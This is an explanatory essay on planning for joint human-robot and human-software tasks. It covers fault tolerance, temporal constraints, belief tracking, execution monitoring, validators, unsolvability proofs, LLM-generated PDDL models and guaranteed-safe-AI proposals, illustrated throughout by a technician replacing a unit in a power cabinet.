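When errors cluster, a plan that cannot survive any faults fails slightly less often, but a plan that can survive some fails more often. With *k* = 2, clustered errors cause about ten times as many failures as unclustered ones, because on a bad day the technician is quite likely to make a third mistake. An engineer who chooses *k* from an average error rate will therefore overestimate the plan's reliability.

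The figures are also calculated as if somebody notices every fault. At the 18% correction rate from Berman's flights, allowing for more faults never raises the independent-error figure above the earlier 85%.

The number of possible histories grows quickly. With three kinds of fault possible at each of twenty steps, there are 1,771 histories with at most two faults. A policy does not always need a separate branch for each history. If a fault only means repeating a step, only the current step and the number of faults so far matter, which gives 21 × 3 = 63 cases. Histories cannot be merged this way when faults have lasting effects, such as a ruined spare or an unplugged cable, because the planner has to track which faults occurred.

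*E-UHTP* (Giacomuzzo, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2025) describes a hierarchical planner that can repair its plans for a robot and a person assembling furniture. When an action fails, the planner removes it from the task tree and inserts a recovery action, such as picking up a dropped part. After the recovery, the planner puts the failed action back for another attempt, and anything that depends on that action has to wait.

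Giacomuzzo and colleagues simulated the assembly of an IKEA chair 100 times at each of five failure rates:

| Chance that each action fails | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to finish | 27 s | 28 s | 34 s | 40 s | 46 s |

Every run ended with a finished chair. This is to be expected from the set-up, because every failure is reported to the planner, every action has a recovery action that repairs the damage, and each retry has a new chance of success. The times are more informative, since they show that even very unreliable steps need not make a job impractically long. But the simulated person chose actions at random, and no real person took part. Giacomuzzo and colleagues leave to future research how a robot could work out its own repairs.

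### Steps whose duration the person determines

A technician can complete every step in the plan and still disrupt it by taking longer than expected. The planner may have only a range for how long a swap will take, such as 8 to 12 minutes.

Suppose the technician sets off at minute 0 and takes 4 to 8 minutes to reach the cabinet. They already know which unit is faulty and start replacing it on arrival, so the power must be off by then and stay off until they finish. A backup battery can keep the equipment running for 14 minutes. The software chooses when to switch the power off and on, but it does not control how long the walk or the replacement takes.

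If the software has to fix both times in advance, it must allow for the worst combination. The technician may arrive as early as minute 4 and finish as late as minute 20 (8 + 12). The limits are:

- The power goes off no later than minute 4.
- The power comes back no earlier than minute 20.
- The power comes back no more than 14 minutes after it went off.

The first and third limits together require the power to be back by minute 18, which contradicts the second. The example is a small temporal network, a set of events with limits on the time between them. A planner can test any such network by writing each limit as a maximum time difference and adding up the differences around every loop. Here the sum is 4 + 14 − 20 = −2, and a negative sum means that no schedule can meet all the limits.

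If the software can react, it can cut the power when the technician arrives and restore it when they finish, so the power is never off for more than 12 minutes. A network is dynamically controllable if some strategy can always meet the limits using only what has happened so far. Algorithms can check this in time polynomial in the number of events.

A small change to the equipment can reverse the answer. Suppose an orderly shutdown takes two minutes. The software must now start it by minute 2, in case the technician arrives at minute 4. But the technician might arrive at minute 8 and finish at minute 20, by which time the power has been off for 16 minutes. For any given walking time there is a good moment to start, but the software has to choose before it knows the walking time. A sensor in the corridor, two minutes' walk from the cabinet, would solve the problem, as would a larger battery.

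Unlike different outcomes, different durations do not necessarily add branches to the plan. "Restore the power when the technician finishes" is one instruction, whether the swap takes 8 minutes or 11½. But the guarantee holds only if the person finishes within the stated time range and the software is notified of each event when it happens. A false confirmation voids the guarantee, even if the software follows the strategy exactly.

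### Planning for the person's choices

People also decide what to do next. Researchers at LAAS, a robotics laboratory in Toulouse, have worked on planning around these decisions for about two decades, and the way their planners model people has changed over that time.

The earliest of these planners, the Human Aware Task Planner (HATP), looks for one shared plan with a timeline for each participant. *Planning Human Centered Robot Activities*, by Montreuil, Clodic and Alami, explains that each action has a cost for each person or robot, which reflects difficulty and preference. The planner adds penalties when a plan breaks social rules, for instance by dividing the effort unfairly or making the person wait for the robot too often. The best plan is the one with the lowest total of costs and penalties.

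In one example, a man called Bob wants a drink on the sofa. The glass is in a closed cupboard and the bottle is on the table. A planner without the social rules gave Bob parts of several tasks and had the robot put the bottle on the sofa for him to pick up. HATP gave Bob the job of getting the glass and left nearly everything to do with the bottle to the robot. HATP took about 16.5 seconds to examine all the possibilities. When Bob specified this division of labour himself, it took 3.9 seconds, because his decision removed most of the alternatives.

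With HATP, the robot proposes a plan and waits for Bob to accept all or part of it. The search nevertheless treats his actions as fixed, so if he accepts the plan and then goes for the bottle first, the plan contains no response. Montreuil and colleagues did not check whether the person was still taking part, and left that to future work.

*HATP/EHDA* (Buisan, Favier and colleagues, 2022) changed how the planner searches. The planner has separate task models for the robot, which it controls, and the person, whom it does not control (EHDA stands for "emulation of human decisions and actions"). It can select the best action when it is the robot's turn, but it has to consider every action the person's model allows when it is the person's turn.

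The group's later papers illustrate this with a robot and a person cooking pasta. The robot turns on the stove, the person fetches the pasta from the next room, and either of them can add salt to the water. The person may start by adding the salt or by fetching the pasta. HATP would choose one of these options for both of them, whereas HATP/EHDA produces a tree with a branch for each, and every branch must end with the pasta in the pot. The tree has the same structure as a strong solution to a nondeterministic problem, with the person's choices in place of uncertain outcomes.

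With *b* choices at each of *n* points, the tree can have *b*ⁿ branches. Two choices at each of ten points give 1,024 branches, and three give 59,049. Actual policies can be much smaller because many choices lead to the same situation or rule out later choices. In *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space* (2026), a policy for a robot arm has 43 branching points, 72 branches and 305 actions. It branches on the robot's observations, not a person's decisions, but it suggests how large a plan someone might have to read.

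The tree covers only choices in the person's task model. Favier (2023), in *Task Planning for a Collaborative Robot*, lists further assumptions, including that people are cooperative and rational and signal their decisions. Favier therefore rejects planning as if the person were an opponent who always makes the most damaging choice. This is sensible for cooking, because a robot that expected sabotage would rarely let people use the stove. It is less suitable for live electrical work, where a cooperative technician can do serious damage by mistake.

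HATP/EHDA also assumes that the robot and the person never act at the same time. *A Model of Concurrent and Compliant Human-Robot Joint Action* (Favier and Alami, 2024) removes this restriction. Its robot acts alongside the person and adapts to whatever the person decides, including a decision to do nothing. In a user study with a simulated robot, participants significantly preferred this behaviour to that of a robot that always imposed its own choices. They also found the collaboration more adaptive and effective, according to Favier's thesis, *Human-aware robot task planning* (2024). The comparison does not show how the robot would fare against one that only sometimes imposed its choices.

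Other recent planners relax different assumptions. *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (2025) deals with people pursuing their own goals, which may conflict with the robot's task. The robot adapts where it can and gives guidance to keep its task achievable. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), the robot has a bank of realistic ways someone might pursue each goal, but the person must keep the same goal throughout. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) allows the goal to change midway, but the robot must already have a complete list of possible goals. It does not need to know every way of achieving a goal, but if a technician abandons the swap to help an injured colleague, the new goal is probably not on the list.

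The E-UHTP planner assigns probabilities to who will do each task and has the robot choose the action with the lowest expected remaining time, rather than preparing a response to every choice. Giacomuzzo and colleagues compared it with a robot that chose randomly among its available actions, running 1,000 simulations of each method on each task. The planner was about 8% faster on a task of 16 actions, 4% on one of 32, and 3% on the chair. These small gains suggest that in some assembly jobs the order of the robot's actions matters little as long as it keeps working.

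### Keeping track of false beliefs

A person's choices depend on what they believe. In the pasta example, the robot may add salt while the person is in the next room. The person comes back, cannot see that the water is salted, and adds more. The pasta is then inedible, even though both followed a sensible plan.

The original HATP/EHDA could not foresee this because it assumed that both of them knew about every action. Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2022), in *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks with Explicit Reasoning*, began to track the person's beliefs separately and to add communication where a difference mattered. The same three researchers set out a fuller method a year later in *Anticipating False Beliefs and Planning Pertinent Reactions in Human-Aware Task Planning*. The planner keeps two values for each fact, the true one and the one the person believes. After each action, it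 updates the person's beliefs by two rules:

- A person who performs an action, or is in the same place as whoever performs it, learns its effects.
- A person learns every visible fact about the place they are in. A lit stove is visible, but salt dissolved in water is not.

The planner ignores a false belief unless the belief would change what the person is likely to do next or the result of that action. For example, if the person wrongly thinks the counter is dirty, the robot does not mention it, because cleaning the counter is the robot's job. The belief about the salt does matter, so the robot can either say "salt added" when the person returns or wait and add the salt in front of them. To keep messages short, the planner searches for the smallest set of facts that would correct the beliefs that matter.

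Favier and colleagues tested the method on 1,536 problems involving cooking, packing boxes and car maintenance. In seven-eighths of them, the person started with at least one false belief. HATP/EHDA solved 7.1% of those and 18.7% of all the problems, while the new planner solved every one. The older planner did worse because it could handle differences in belief only if a modeller wrote special operators for them. The new planner's plans included a message in 72.6% of cases, or 68.1% if the robot could also wait to be seen. All the people were simulated and formed beliefs exactly according to the two rules, whereas a real cook may be in the kitchen and not notice the salt because they are looking at their phone.

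The cabinet job has a similar problem. If the software cuts the power while the technician is walking over, every fault light will be dark when they arrive. They may conclude that nothing is wrong and go back to their desk. The software could send a message that the power is off, or wait to cut it until the technician is there to see the lights go out.

This method assumes that the person always holds a definite belief, whether true or false. In practice, someone who has been out of the room often knows that they don't know what has changed. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) therefore models the person's beliefs as a set of possible worlds, as in Moore's analysis of knowledge. While the person is away, the set grows to include everything the robot might have done. When they return, they rule out the worlds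 that conflict with what they see. If they still lack a fact they need for their next action, they can ask, or the robot can tell them.

This realism is expensive. If the robot has *m* possible actions at each step and takes up to *K* steps while the person is away, and the person then has *b* choices, the planner may have to explore on the order of *b* × *m*ᴷ states. Shekhar and colleagues measured the effect in a task where a robot and a person sort cubes into boxes:

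| Cubes | Boxes | Most robot actions while apart | States explored | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | transparent | 2 | 218 | 9 seconds |
| 3 | transparent | 2 | 1,643 | 10 minutes |
| 3 | transparent | 4 | 4,107 | 2.8 hours |
| 3 | opaque | 4 | 5,607 | 3.5 hours |

The last two plans have only five branches each. Most of the planning concerns what the person might think has happened, rather than what they might do. Shekhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits short face-to-face tasks. Their planner also assumes that the person correctly understands the robot's abilities and tasks, even when the person is mistaken about the facts.

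People can also be wrong about which plans will work. *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs* (Zhang and Williams, 2023) gives an example in which a robot fetches a mug or a glass while a person gets coffee or juice. The mug must go with the coffee and the glass with the juice, but the person thinks any combination is fine. The robot can wait to see which drink the person chooses, explain the rule, or announce that it intends to have coffee. It tracks execution by adding each action to a list of constraints. If the constraints contradict one another, no workable plan remains. The method assumes that everyone sees every action.

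All these belief-tracking methods look for errors in the human's beliefs. In Favier and colleagues' planner, the robot's own beliefs are true by definition, even about things a person did out of its sight. The software at the cabinet, however, can have incomplete or false beliefs. If the technician is sure that unit 2 is faulty but the fault is in unit 3, the software cannot correct the mistake, because it has no information about which unit failed. If the technician reports the swap too early, the software will falsely believe that the unit has been replaced.

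### Execution monitoring

A monitor compares what is happening with what the plan requires. The simplest version compares the current state with the state the planner predicted and stops if they differ at all. This is too strict, because many differences are harmless. For instance, the rest of the plan after the swap does not depend on whether the technician still has a second spare.

A better test asks only for the facts that the remaining steps depend on. The planner can find these by working backwards from the goal. If *N* is the set of facts needed after an action *a*, and *a* does not delete any of them, then the set needed before it is

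pre(*a*) ∪ (*N* \ add(*a*))

In words, the facts needed before an action are its own preconditions, plus whatever the later steps need that the action does not supply.

For the seven-step cabinet plan, the goal is {power on, unit working}. The last step, restore_power, supplies "power on" and requires "power off". "Unit working" must already hold. Going back one more step, swap_unit supplies "unit working", so that fact drops out and the preconditions of the swap come in. The full result, read from the bottom up, includes "has agreed" as a precondition for walking to the cabinet:

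| Next step | Facts that the rest of the plan needs |
|---|---|
| 1. ask_technician | at desk, power on, spare in hand, unit faulty |
| 2. agree | asked, at desk, power on, spare in hand, unit faulty |
| 3. walk_to_cabinet | has agreed, at desk, power on, spare in hand, unit faulty |
| 4. read_fault_light | has agreed, at cabinet, power on, spare in hand, unit faulty |
| 5. cut_power | knows which unit is faulty, has agreed, at cabinet, power on, spare in hand, unit faulty |
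| 6. swap_unit | knows which unit is faulty, has agreed, at cabinet, power off, spare in hand, unit faulty |
| 7. restore_power | power off, unit working |
| (finished) | power on, unit working |

Before each step, the monitor checks that its record of the current state contains all the facts in that row. This catches some problems long before they would stop the work. If the technician leaves the spare on the desk, the check fails at step 4, while the power is still on. A monitor that checked only the next step's preconditions would not detect the problem until step 6, when the power is already off.

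The monitor can also use the table to choose the next step, by starting at the bottom and taking the first row whose facts all hold. If a swap fails and nothing changes, the facts for step 6 still hold, so the technician tries again. The program that carried out Shakey's plans used a table built on this principle. FONDANT's policies have a similar form. Each instruction pairs a set of facts with an action and a rank, and the executor follows the lowest-ranked instruction whose facts all hold.

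#### Confirmations and measurements

The test checks only the software's record, so it can pass when the record is wrong. Suppose the technician reports that the swap is done while still tightening screws, before the unit is connected. The software takes the report as proof that swap_unit happened and applies the operator's effects to its record, removing "unit faulty" and adding "unit working". The test before step 7 requires "power off" and "unit working". The record now contains both, so the monitor approves the step and the software restores the power.

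The planner used the operator's effects to predict the next state, and a confirmation copies that prediction into the record. The monitor then compares the prediction with itself, so this test would have passed whatever the technician did at the cabinet.

A measurement depends on the actual state of the cabinet. If a sensor on the latch shows that the unit is not locked in place, the software does not record "unit working", the test fails and the power stays off. The sensor needs its own power supply because it has to work while the cabinet's power is off. The fault lights would show whether the new unit works, but only after the software has restored the power, which is too late to protect the technician.

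Even with a perfect latch sensor, restoring the power can be dangerous, because the technician may have locked the unit in place and still have a hand inside the cabinet. Both facts for step 7 would be true. The backward calculation finds everything the plan needs according to the model, so it misses any condition the model omits. Here, "technician clear" is missing from the table because no operator includes it. The remedy is to make "door closed" a precondition of restore_power and measure it with the door switch from the model-checking example.

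Software has no practical way to sense some facts, such as whether the technician knows which unit is faulty. It could ask for the number on the unit, which is a better check than asking for a "yes, I've checked" because someone who has not looked would have to guess. But a mistaken technician would give the number of a real unit, and the software would have no reason to reject it. When the plan needs a person's agreement, their answer is itself the required fact, so there is nothing better to measure.

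#### Replanning

Sometimes no row in the table matches the current state. Suppose the technician is already at the cabinet with the spare when the software requests help, and the power is on. Step 2 needs them at the desk and step 4 needs their agreement, so neither row matches. Although this situation is better than the one planned for, the planner has to make a new plan from the current state. The new plan skips the walk.

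Replanning avoids the growth in branches because the planner deals only with what has happened. It can also respond to events that nobody would put in a tree in advance. Favier and colleagues' belief-tracking planner prepares for a person's predictable trip to fetch the pasta, but the software that supervises execution handles an unexpected phone call.

The disadvantage of replanning is that it starts after the departure from the plan, when some options may be gone. If a planner relies on replanning, the power could be cut and the technician could then ruin the only spare, leaving no plan that can repair the unit. A planner that allowed for one fault would have included a request for a second spare before the power was cut. It makes sense to plan ahead for departures that are common or cannot be undone, and to replan for the rest. If a reviewer approved the original plan, replanning raises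 the question of whether that approval covers the new one.

The planner must also start from the right state. After a false confirmation, its record would show the unit as working, so the new plan would repeat the old mistake and not send the technician back.

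## What checking a plan establishes

A program called a validator can check a plan against the domain model before anyone carries it out, including every new plan that comes from replanning. In *VAL*, Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe a widely used validator that they first built to check several thousand plans from a planning competition.

For a classical plan, a validator works out the state after each step, as shown in the first section for the four-step cabinet plan. It rejects the plan if the current state lacks a precondition of the next action, or if the final state lacks a goal fact.

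Plans whose actions have durations need more tests. VAL treats the start and end of each action as separate events. If swap_unit needs the power off throughout, VAL checks the power again after any other action that takes place during the swap. Quantities that change continuously, such as a battery's charge, are harder to check because a condition can hold at both ends of an interval and fail in between. In one of Howey and colleagues' examples, *t*⁴ − 3*t* + 1 has to stay above zero between time 0 and time 3. It equals 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but −1 at time 1.

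A validator works the same way whether a person or a program wrote the plan. Howey and colleagues also wanted to check plans written by people, whose goals may be too political, ambiguous or changeable to express in a planning language. In a space operations project, the validator VAL checked plans and suggested repairs for the invalid ones.

### Why checking is easier than planning

A validator checks only the actions in the plan, in order, whereas a planner has to choose them from all possible actions. Bylander showed that planning remains PSPACE-complete even if each operator has at most two preconditions and two effects (*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, 1994, as noted by Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS11*, 2026).

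In *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) gave Fast Downward, a leading classical planner, three minutes for each of 102 block-stacking problems. It failed to solve 15 of them. In the hardest group where it solved any, its first plans averaged 484 actions. A computer can check a plan of that length in a fraction of a second by testing and applying each action in turn.

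Checking a plan is only easy relative to the plan's length, and plans can be very long. Moving a tower of 20 discs in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575, and a validator has to check every one.

### Errors in the validator

Because checking is so much simpler, people can trust a plan from a large, complicated planner if they trust the much smaller validator that checked it. But validators can have bugs too. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found that the validator VAL could accept invalid plans because it treated certain different facts as the same, apparently by running the names in them together. Suppose a building has a cabinet C in row AB and a cabinet BC in row A. A validator with this bug could accept that the second cabinet is isolated when only the first is, because the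 row and cabinet names run together as ABC in both cases.

The competition problems had not exposed this bug. Abdulaziz and Lammich therefore wrote a validator and used a theorem-proving program called Isabelle/HOL to prove that the validator accepts a plan if and only if the problem is well formed and the plan is valid. Their definition of a valid plan takes 50 lines, compared with 224 lines of code for the same part of VAL. The definition is short enough for a person to check carefully, which is necessary because the proof only shows that the validator matches it. The proof also doesn't cover the parser, which reads the files. If the parser dropped a precondition, the verified part would check the plan against a problem that lacks that precondition.

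*Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) points out that ambiguities in planning languages have led to different interpretations of which plans are correct when actions have durations. One difficult question is whether two actions can start or end at exactly the same moment. The paper precisely defines correctness for part of PDDL2.1 and provides a validator proven to follow this definition.

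### From a valid plan to a safe one

It is tempting to conclude that a plan is safe because it passed the check. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The validator accepted the plan.
2. Any plan that the validator accepts is valid according to the domain model.
3. When people and machines carry out a valid plan, the facts that the model predicts come true.
4. If those facts come true, nobody gets hurt.
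5. So the plan is safe to carry out.

A verified validator makes premise 2 very reliable. Premise 3 is much weaker, because the initial state may be wrong, an operator may omit an effect, and people may not do what the operator describes. A better validator cannot raise the 82% success rate of the earlier plan with twenty manual steps, because it doesn't check whether people carry out those steps correctly.

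The four-step cabinet plan from the first section shows that premise 4 can be false even when the other premises are true. If everything goes exactly as the model predicts, the final state contains both "power on" and "at cabinet", so the power returns while the technician is still at the cabinet, perhaps with a hand inside. The validator accepts the plan because no precondition or goal rules this out.

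An engineer can correct the model by making "at desk" a precondition of restore_power. The technician then needs a way to get back, so the model also needs a new operator:

| Operator | Executor | Preconditions | Add effects | Delete effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walk_back | technician | at cabinet | at desk | at cabinet |
| restore_power | software | power off, **at desk** | power on | power off |

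With these changes, the validator rejects the old plan and accepts one with five steps:

| Step | Old plan | New plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cut_power: passes | cut_power: passes |
| 2 | walk_to_cabinet: passes | walk_to_cabinet: passes |
| 3 | swap_unit: passes | swap_unit: passes |
| 4 | restore_power: **fails**, "at desk" is missing | walk_back: passes |
| 5 | | restore_power: passes |
| Goal | not tested | power on, unit working: passes |

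The correction is easy to get wrong if there are several technicians. The obvious way to write it in PDDL is to give restore_power a technician as a parameter and require that technician to be at the desk. But the planner chooses who fills the blank. If Ann is at her desk and Bob is at the cabinet, the planner can choose Ann, and the validator will accept the plan. The precondition has to cover everyone:

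```
(forall (?t - technician) (at_desk ?t))
```

### Proving that no plan exists

If the engineer adds the new precondition but forgets walk_back, there is no plan. If a planner reports this, a validator has nothing to check, because there is no sequence of actions to follow.

A report that a problem is impossible could easily be wrong. Göbel and colleagues also had a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, solve the block-stacking problems by trying one action at a time. It gave up on six problems, judging them impossible, but found valid plans for four of them when it wrote out whole plans instead.

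Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, describe a kind of proof that a separate program can check. The planner supplies a set of states with three properties:

- The set contains the initial state.
- It contains no state in which the goal holds.
- No action leads from a state in the set to one outside it.

Any plan would have to start inside the set and end outside it, which is impossible. For the cabinet model without walk_back, the set can contain every state that meets these conditions:

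- The power is either on or off, but not both.
- The technician is in exactly one of the two places.
- Either the unit is not yet working, or the power is off and the technician is at the cabinet.

The only action that makes the unit work is swap_unit, which requires the power to be off and the technician to be at the cabinet. After that, restore_power is impossible because, in the model, the technician can never get back to the desk. A real technician can walk back, but the certificate is still correct because, like a valid plan, it establishes something only about the model.

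If a planner proposes work on a live cabinet and reports that there is no alternative, a reviewer could ask for a proof that the problem has no solution once the model forbids live work. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, explain that a plan is usually short and is itself proof that a problem can be solved, whereas a proof of unsolvability can be exponentially long in the size of the problem. They extended verified checking of unsolvability proofs to problems whose actions have durations.

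A similar proof can show that a plan is optimal, meaning that no valid plan has a lower cost. A valid plan may not be optimal. In the corrected cabinet model, the software could cut the power, restore it and cut it again before the technician sets off, and the resulting seven-step plan would still be valid. In *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025), the planner produces a certificate that no goal state is reachable for less than the plan's cost. A validator confirms the plan and its cost, and another program checks the certificate.

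An optimal plan is not necessarily safe either. In the original model, the dangerous four-step plan is optimal if the best plan is the one with the fewest actions, since walking back would make it longer.

### Forbidden states

The "at desk" precondition applies only to restore_power. The corrected model would still allow a plan in which the technician walks to the cabinet before the software cuts the power. A modeller can rule out a dangerous state by forbidding it directly, whichever actions would lead to it.

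PDDL3, a later version of the planning language, makes this possible. As Gerevini and Long (2006) explain in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, a modeller can require a condition to hold always, at some time, at most once, or before a deadline. They mention safety conditions as one use, since these are not physical limits but every valid plan still has to respect them. For the cabinet, the constraint could be:

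```
(:constraints
  (forall (?t - technician)
    (always (not (and (power_on) (at_cabinet ?t))))))
```

A validator can test this in every state as it follows the plan. In *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*, King's College London lists versions of VAL that handle such constraints. The five-step plan passes. The old plan fails in its last state, and a plan that starts with the walk fails after one step.

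Gerevini and Long also allow soft constraints, which a plan may break for a penalty. These are unsuitable for serious hazards. Suppose a soft constraint replaced the "at desk" precondition of restore_power, breaking it added a penalty of 10, and walking back to the desk added 12. The plan with the lowest total would restore the power while the technician was still at the cabinet.

Planners can also apply constraints during the search instead of leaving them to a validator. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) gives examples of machines carrying out orders too literally, such as a program that frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable files. The paper's planner follows "dont-disturb" constraints that take priority over its orders, such as never deleting a file without a backup on tape. When an action could violate a constraint, the planner can add steps to prevent the violation,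 such as making the backup first. If it finds no way to prevent the violation, it rejects the action. In the cabinet example, such a planner could itself add the step in which the technician walks back.

Their method also contains a shortcut that would allow the dangerous plan. The planner may ignore a threat if the effect that causes it was already true in the initial state. "Power on" was true at the start, so the planner could add restore_power while the technician is at the cabinet, even though this breaks the constraint as Weld and Etzioni define it. The shortcut works for constraints on a single fact, but not for constraints on combinations of facts, like this one. A separate validator that tested every state of the finished plan would catch the mistake.

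#### What a constraint can protect

A constraint can refer only to facts in the model. If a cleaner is leaning into the cabinet when the power returns, the plan still satisfies the constraint, because the model doesn't include the cleaner's location. Weld and Etzioni assume that the planner has complete and correct information and that nothing else changes the world. They leave open how to relax those assumptions and whether such constraints are the right way to represent harm.

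A constraint can also forbid too much if the model's facts are too coarse. In the version of the job where the technician has to find out which unit is faulty, the fault lights work only while the power is on. The constraint forbids the technician from being at the cabinet at that time, so the job has no plan. The danger is an open cabinet with the power on, so if the model has facts for the door, the constraint can instead require the door to be closed whenever the power is on. The technician can then read the lights through the closed door, and stay at the cabinet afterwards as long as the door is closed before the power returns.

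### Domain models written by language models

Writing these facts and operators by hand is slow, as the year spent on the spacewalk model shows. A proposal on the internet forum LessWrong, intended to make AI safer, would have a large language model do it. The model would describe the situation in a planning language such as STRIPS, a classical planner such as Fast Downward would find a plan, and the plan would be translated into plain language or directly into commands. The proposal's author argues that language models are black boxes that nobody can reliably align by adjusting them, whereas a planner can obey hard constraints, including a formal definition of not harming people. Alternatively, a program could assess the sentiment of each step.

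The author worries that STRIPS is very primitive, that richer languages would need new planners, and that the number of possible plans would grow explosively. Giving language models a larger part in the planning might help, but it would bring back the black boxes, though perhaps smaller ones that are easier to interpret. One commenter expected people to ask how the design was any safer, and doubted that anyone could strictly formalise not harming humans. The commenter preferred rules in ordinary language, with internal checks and review by people using AI tools. In reply, the user installgentoo suggested building a demonstration with GPT-4 and Fast Downward.

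The commenter's doubt is justified, because the constraint would depend on a description that the language model writes. If that description leaves out the fact that the technician is at the cabinet, no constraint about the technician's location can work. The design still has an advantage, because an engineer can read, test and reuse a domain model, which is much harder with the internal workings of a language model.

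#### How accurate the models are

An early test of using language models to write operators had mixed results. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to write 41 operators for a household robot, a delivery problem and a tyre-changing problem. PDDL experts found 59 errors, or roughly one for every seven parameters and facts in the corrected operators. GPT-3.5 made more than 350 errors.

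Only three of GPT-4's 59 errors were syntax errors, which a validation tool can detect from the model alone. The other 56 were errors about how the world works. For example, the operator for picking up an object ignored the possibility that other objects were stacked on top of it. Such an operator is valid PDDL, and a validator would accept plans that use it.

GPT-4 corrected all 56 of these errors after 59 comments in plain English, such as a reminder that food can no longer be picked up after mashing. Guan and colleagues designed the system for people who don't know PDDL, and it translates the operators into ordinary language for them. But in the test, experts found the errors, so the result doesn't show how many a technician would notice.

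With the corrected models, using a classical planner worked far better than asking GPT-4 to plan:

| Method | Household tasks solved | Delivery tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 writes the plan | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4 writes the plan and revises it after VAL reports errors | 48% | 33% |
| Fast Downward finds the plan | 95% | 100% |

The classical planner's plans sometimes included odd actions that the planning model allowed, such as putting a knife on a toaster. GPT-4's plans rarely did, presumably because it had learned what people normally do in kitchens.

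Language models have improved greatly since then, and *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) claims in its title that the strongest ones now plan about as well as specialised programs. Validators are still as useful, since they can check a language model's plan as easily as any other. But one argument for the LessWrong design, that language models plan poorly, is now weaker.

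Translating a goal is easier than writing a whole domain model. Balyo and Chrpa (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, gave six language models informal goals written by video game testers to translate into PDDL. All six were right more than 92% of the time, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. Some of the remaining errors came from ambiguous wording. Even at 96%, one goal in 25 is mistranslated, and a planner may then find a valid plan for the wrong goal.

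Researchers have to decide what counts as correct for a whole domain model. *Documentation Retrieval Improves Planning Language Generation* (2025) reports two scores, one for files without syntax errors and one for files that lead to a correct plan. *PDDLCoder* (2026) introduces a test with 23 domains, in which a language model writes all the files and a simulator runs the resulting plans. The paper does not claim that the generated models are equivalent to the originals, because the same description can have several valid encodings.

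Running the plans in a simulator is a better test than checking syntax, because a plan that relies on a missing precondition can fail there. But the simulator can reveal only the hazards in its own model. If the simulated cabinet had no fact for the technician's hands, the dangerous four-step plan would succeed every time. The test also covers only the plans that the planner produces, so an operator with a missing delete effect may cause no trouble in one job but allow an impossible plan in the next.

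Tools can help correct the models as well as score them. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) uses feedback from a planner. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) supplies sample problems, plans that should work, and landmarks, which are facts that every successful plan must make true at some point. Plans that should work are good for exposing operators that are too strict. For the cabinet, the more important examples would be plans that should fail, such as restoring the power while someone is inside, but a person has to think of these first.

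### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same basic idea to AI systems in general. They argue that such systems could come with quantitative safety guarantees, which would require three components:

| Component | What it does | Counterpart in the cabinet example |
|---|---|---|
| World model | describes mathematically how the system affects the world | the initial state and the operators |
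| Safety specification | defines which effects are acceptable | the power is never on while the door is open |
| Verifier | proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model | the validator |

If the world model is accurate, the specification excludes everything unacceptable and the proof is correct, then nothing unacceptable will happen. The disagreement is about whether anyone can build all three for tasks that matter.

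One objection is that proofs about a powerful AI system in a complicated world would be too hard to find. Unsolvability certificates can be long, which suggests that this difficulty is real, since proving that no bad state is reachable is very similar to proving that a planning problem has no solution. But this is the difficulty that better AI is most likely to reduce, because a program can search for a proof by any method, however opaque, and a small checker can then test the result.

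Better proofs don't help if the world model is wrong. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of an accident is at most one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. If that omission could make an accident certain, the overall risk could be as high as about 1%, with almost all of it coming from the possible omission. Lowering the proven bound to one in ten million would hardly change the total.

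The specification has a similar weakness. Weld and Etzioni asked in 1994 how to formalise harm, and the LessWrong commenter doubted that anyone could do it strictly. Defenders of guaranteed safety can reply that narrow tasks don't need a general definition. A rule about power and an open door is precise enough for one cabinet. But a narrower rule covers fewer kinds of harm, so this reply works best for systems that can do only a few things.

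The world model can be cautious instead of complete, which is a good reply to the worry about it. An engineer doesn't have to predict what the technician will do if the model allows the technician to do anything at any time, including opening the door at the worst moment. The cabinet can have a switch that physically cuts the power whenever the door opens. The guarantee then holds whether or not the technician follows the plan. It depends on the switch working, the power disappearing quickly enough, and the closed door keeping people away from live parts, all of which an electrician can test.

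## What human approval adds to a valid plan

A door switch can protect a technician whatever the plan contains, but many hazards have no switch. Organisations therefore often have a person approve a plan before anyone acts on it. Approval is a reviewer's permission to carry out a proposed plan. It can express three judgements that a validator does not make:

- The model is right. The operators and the initial state describe this cabinet and this technician well enough.
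- The goal is right. Somebody wants the unit replaced now, and the goal leaves out nothing that matters.
- The costs and risks are acceptable. For instance, the repair is worth cutting the power to a whole row of cabinets.

A signature does not show which of these the reviewer considered. A supervisor may know what an outage would cost but not that the floor by the cabinet is wet. A form with a separate question for each of the three would reveal such gaps, and different people could answer different questions.

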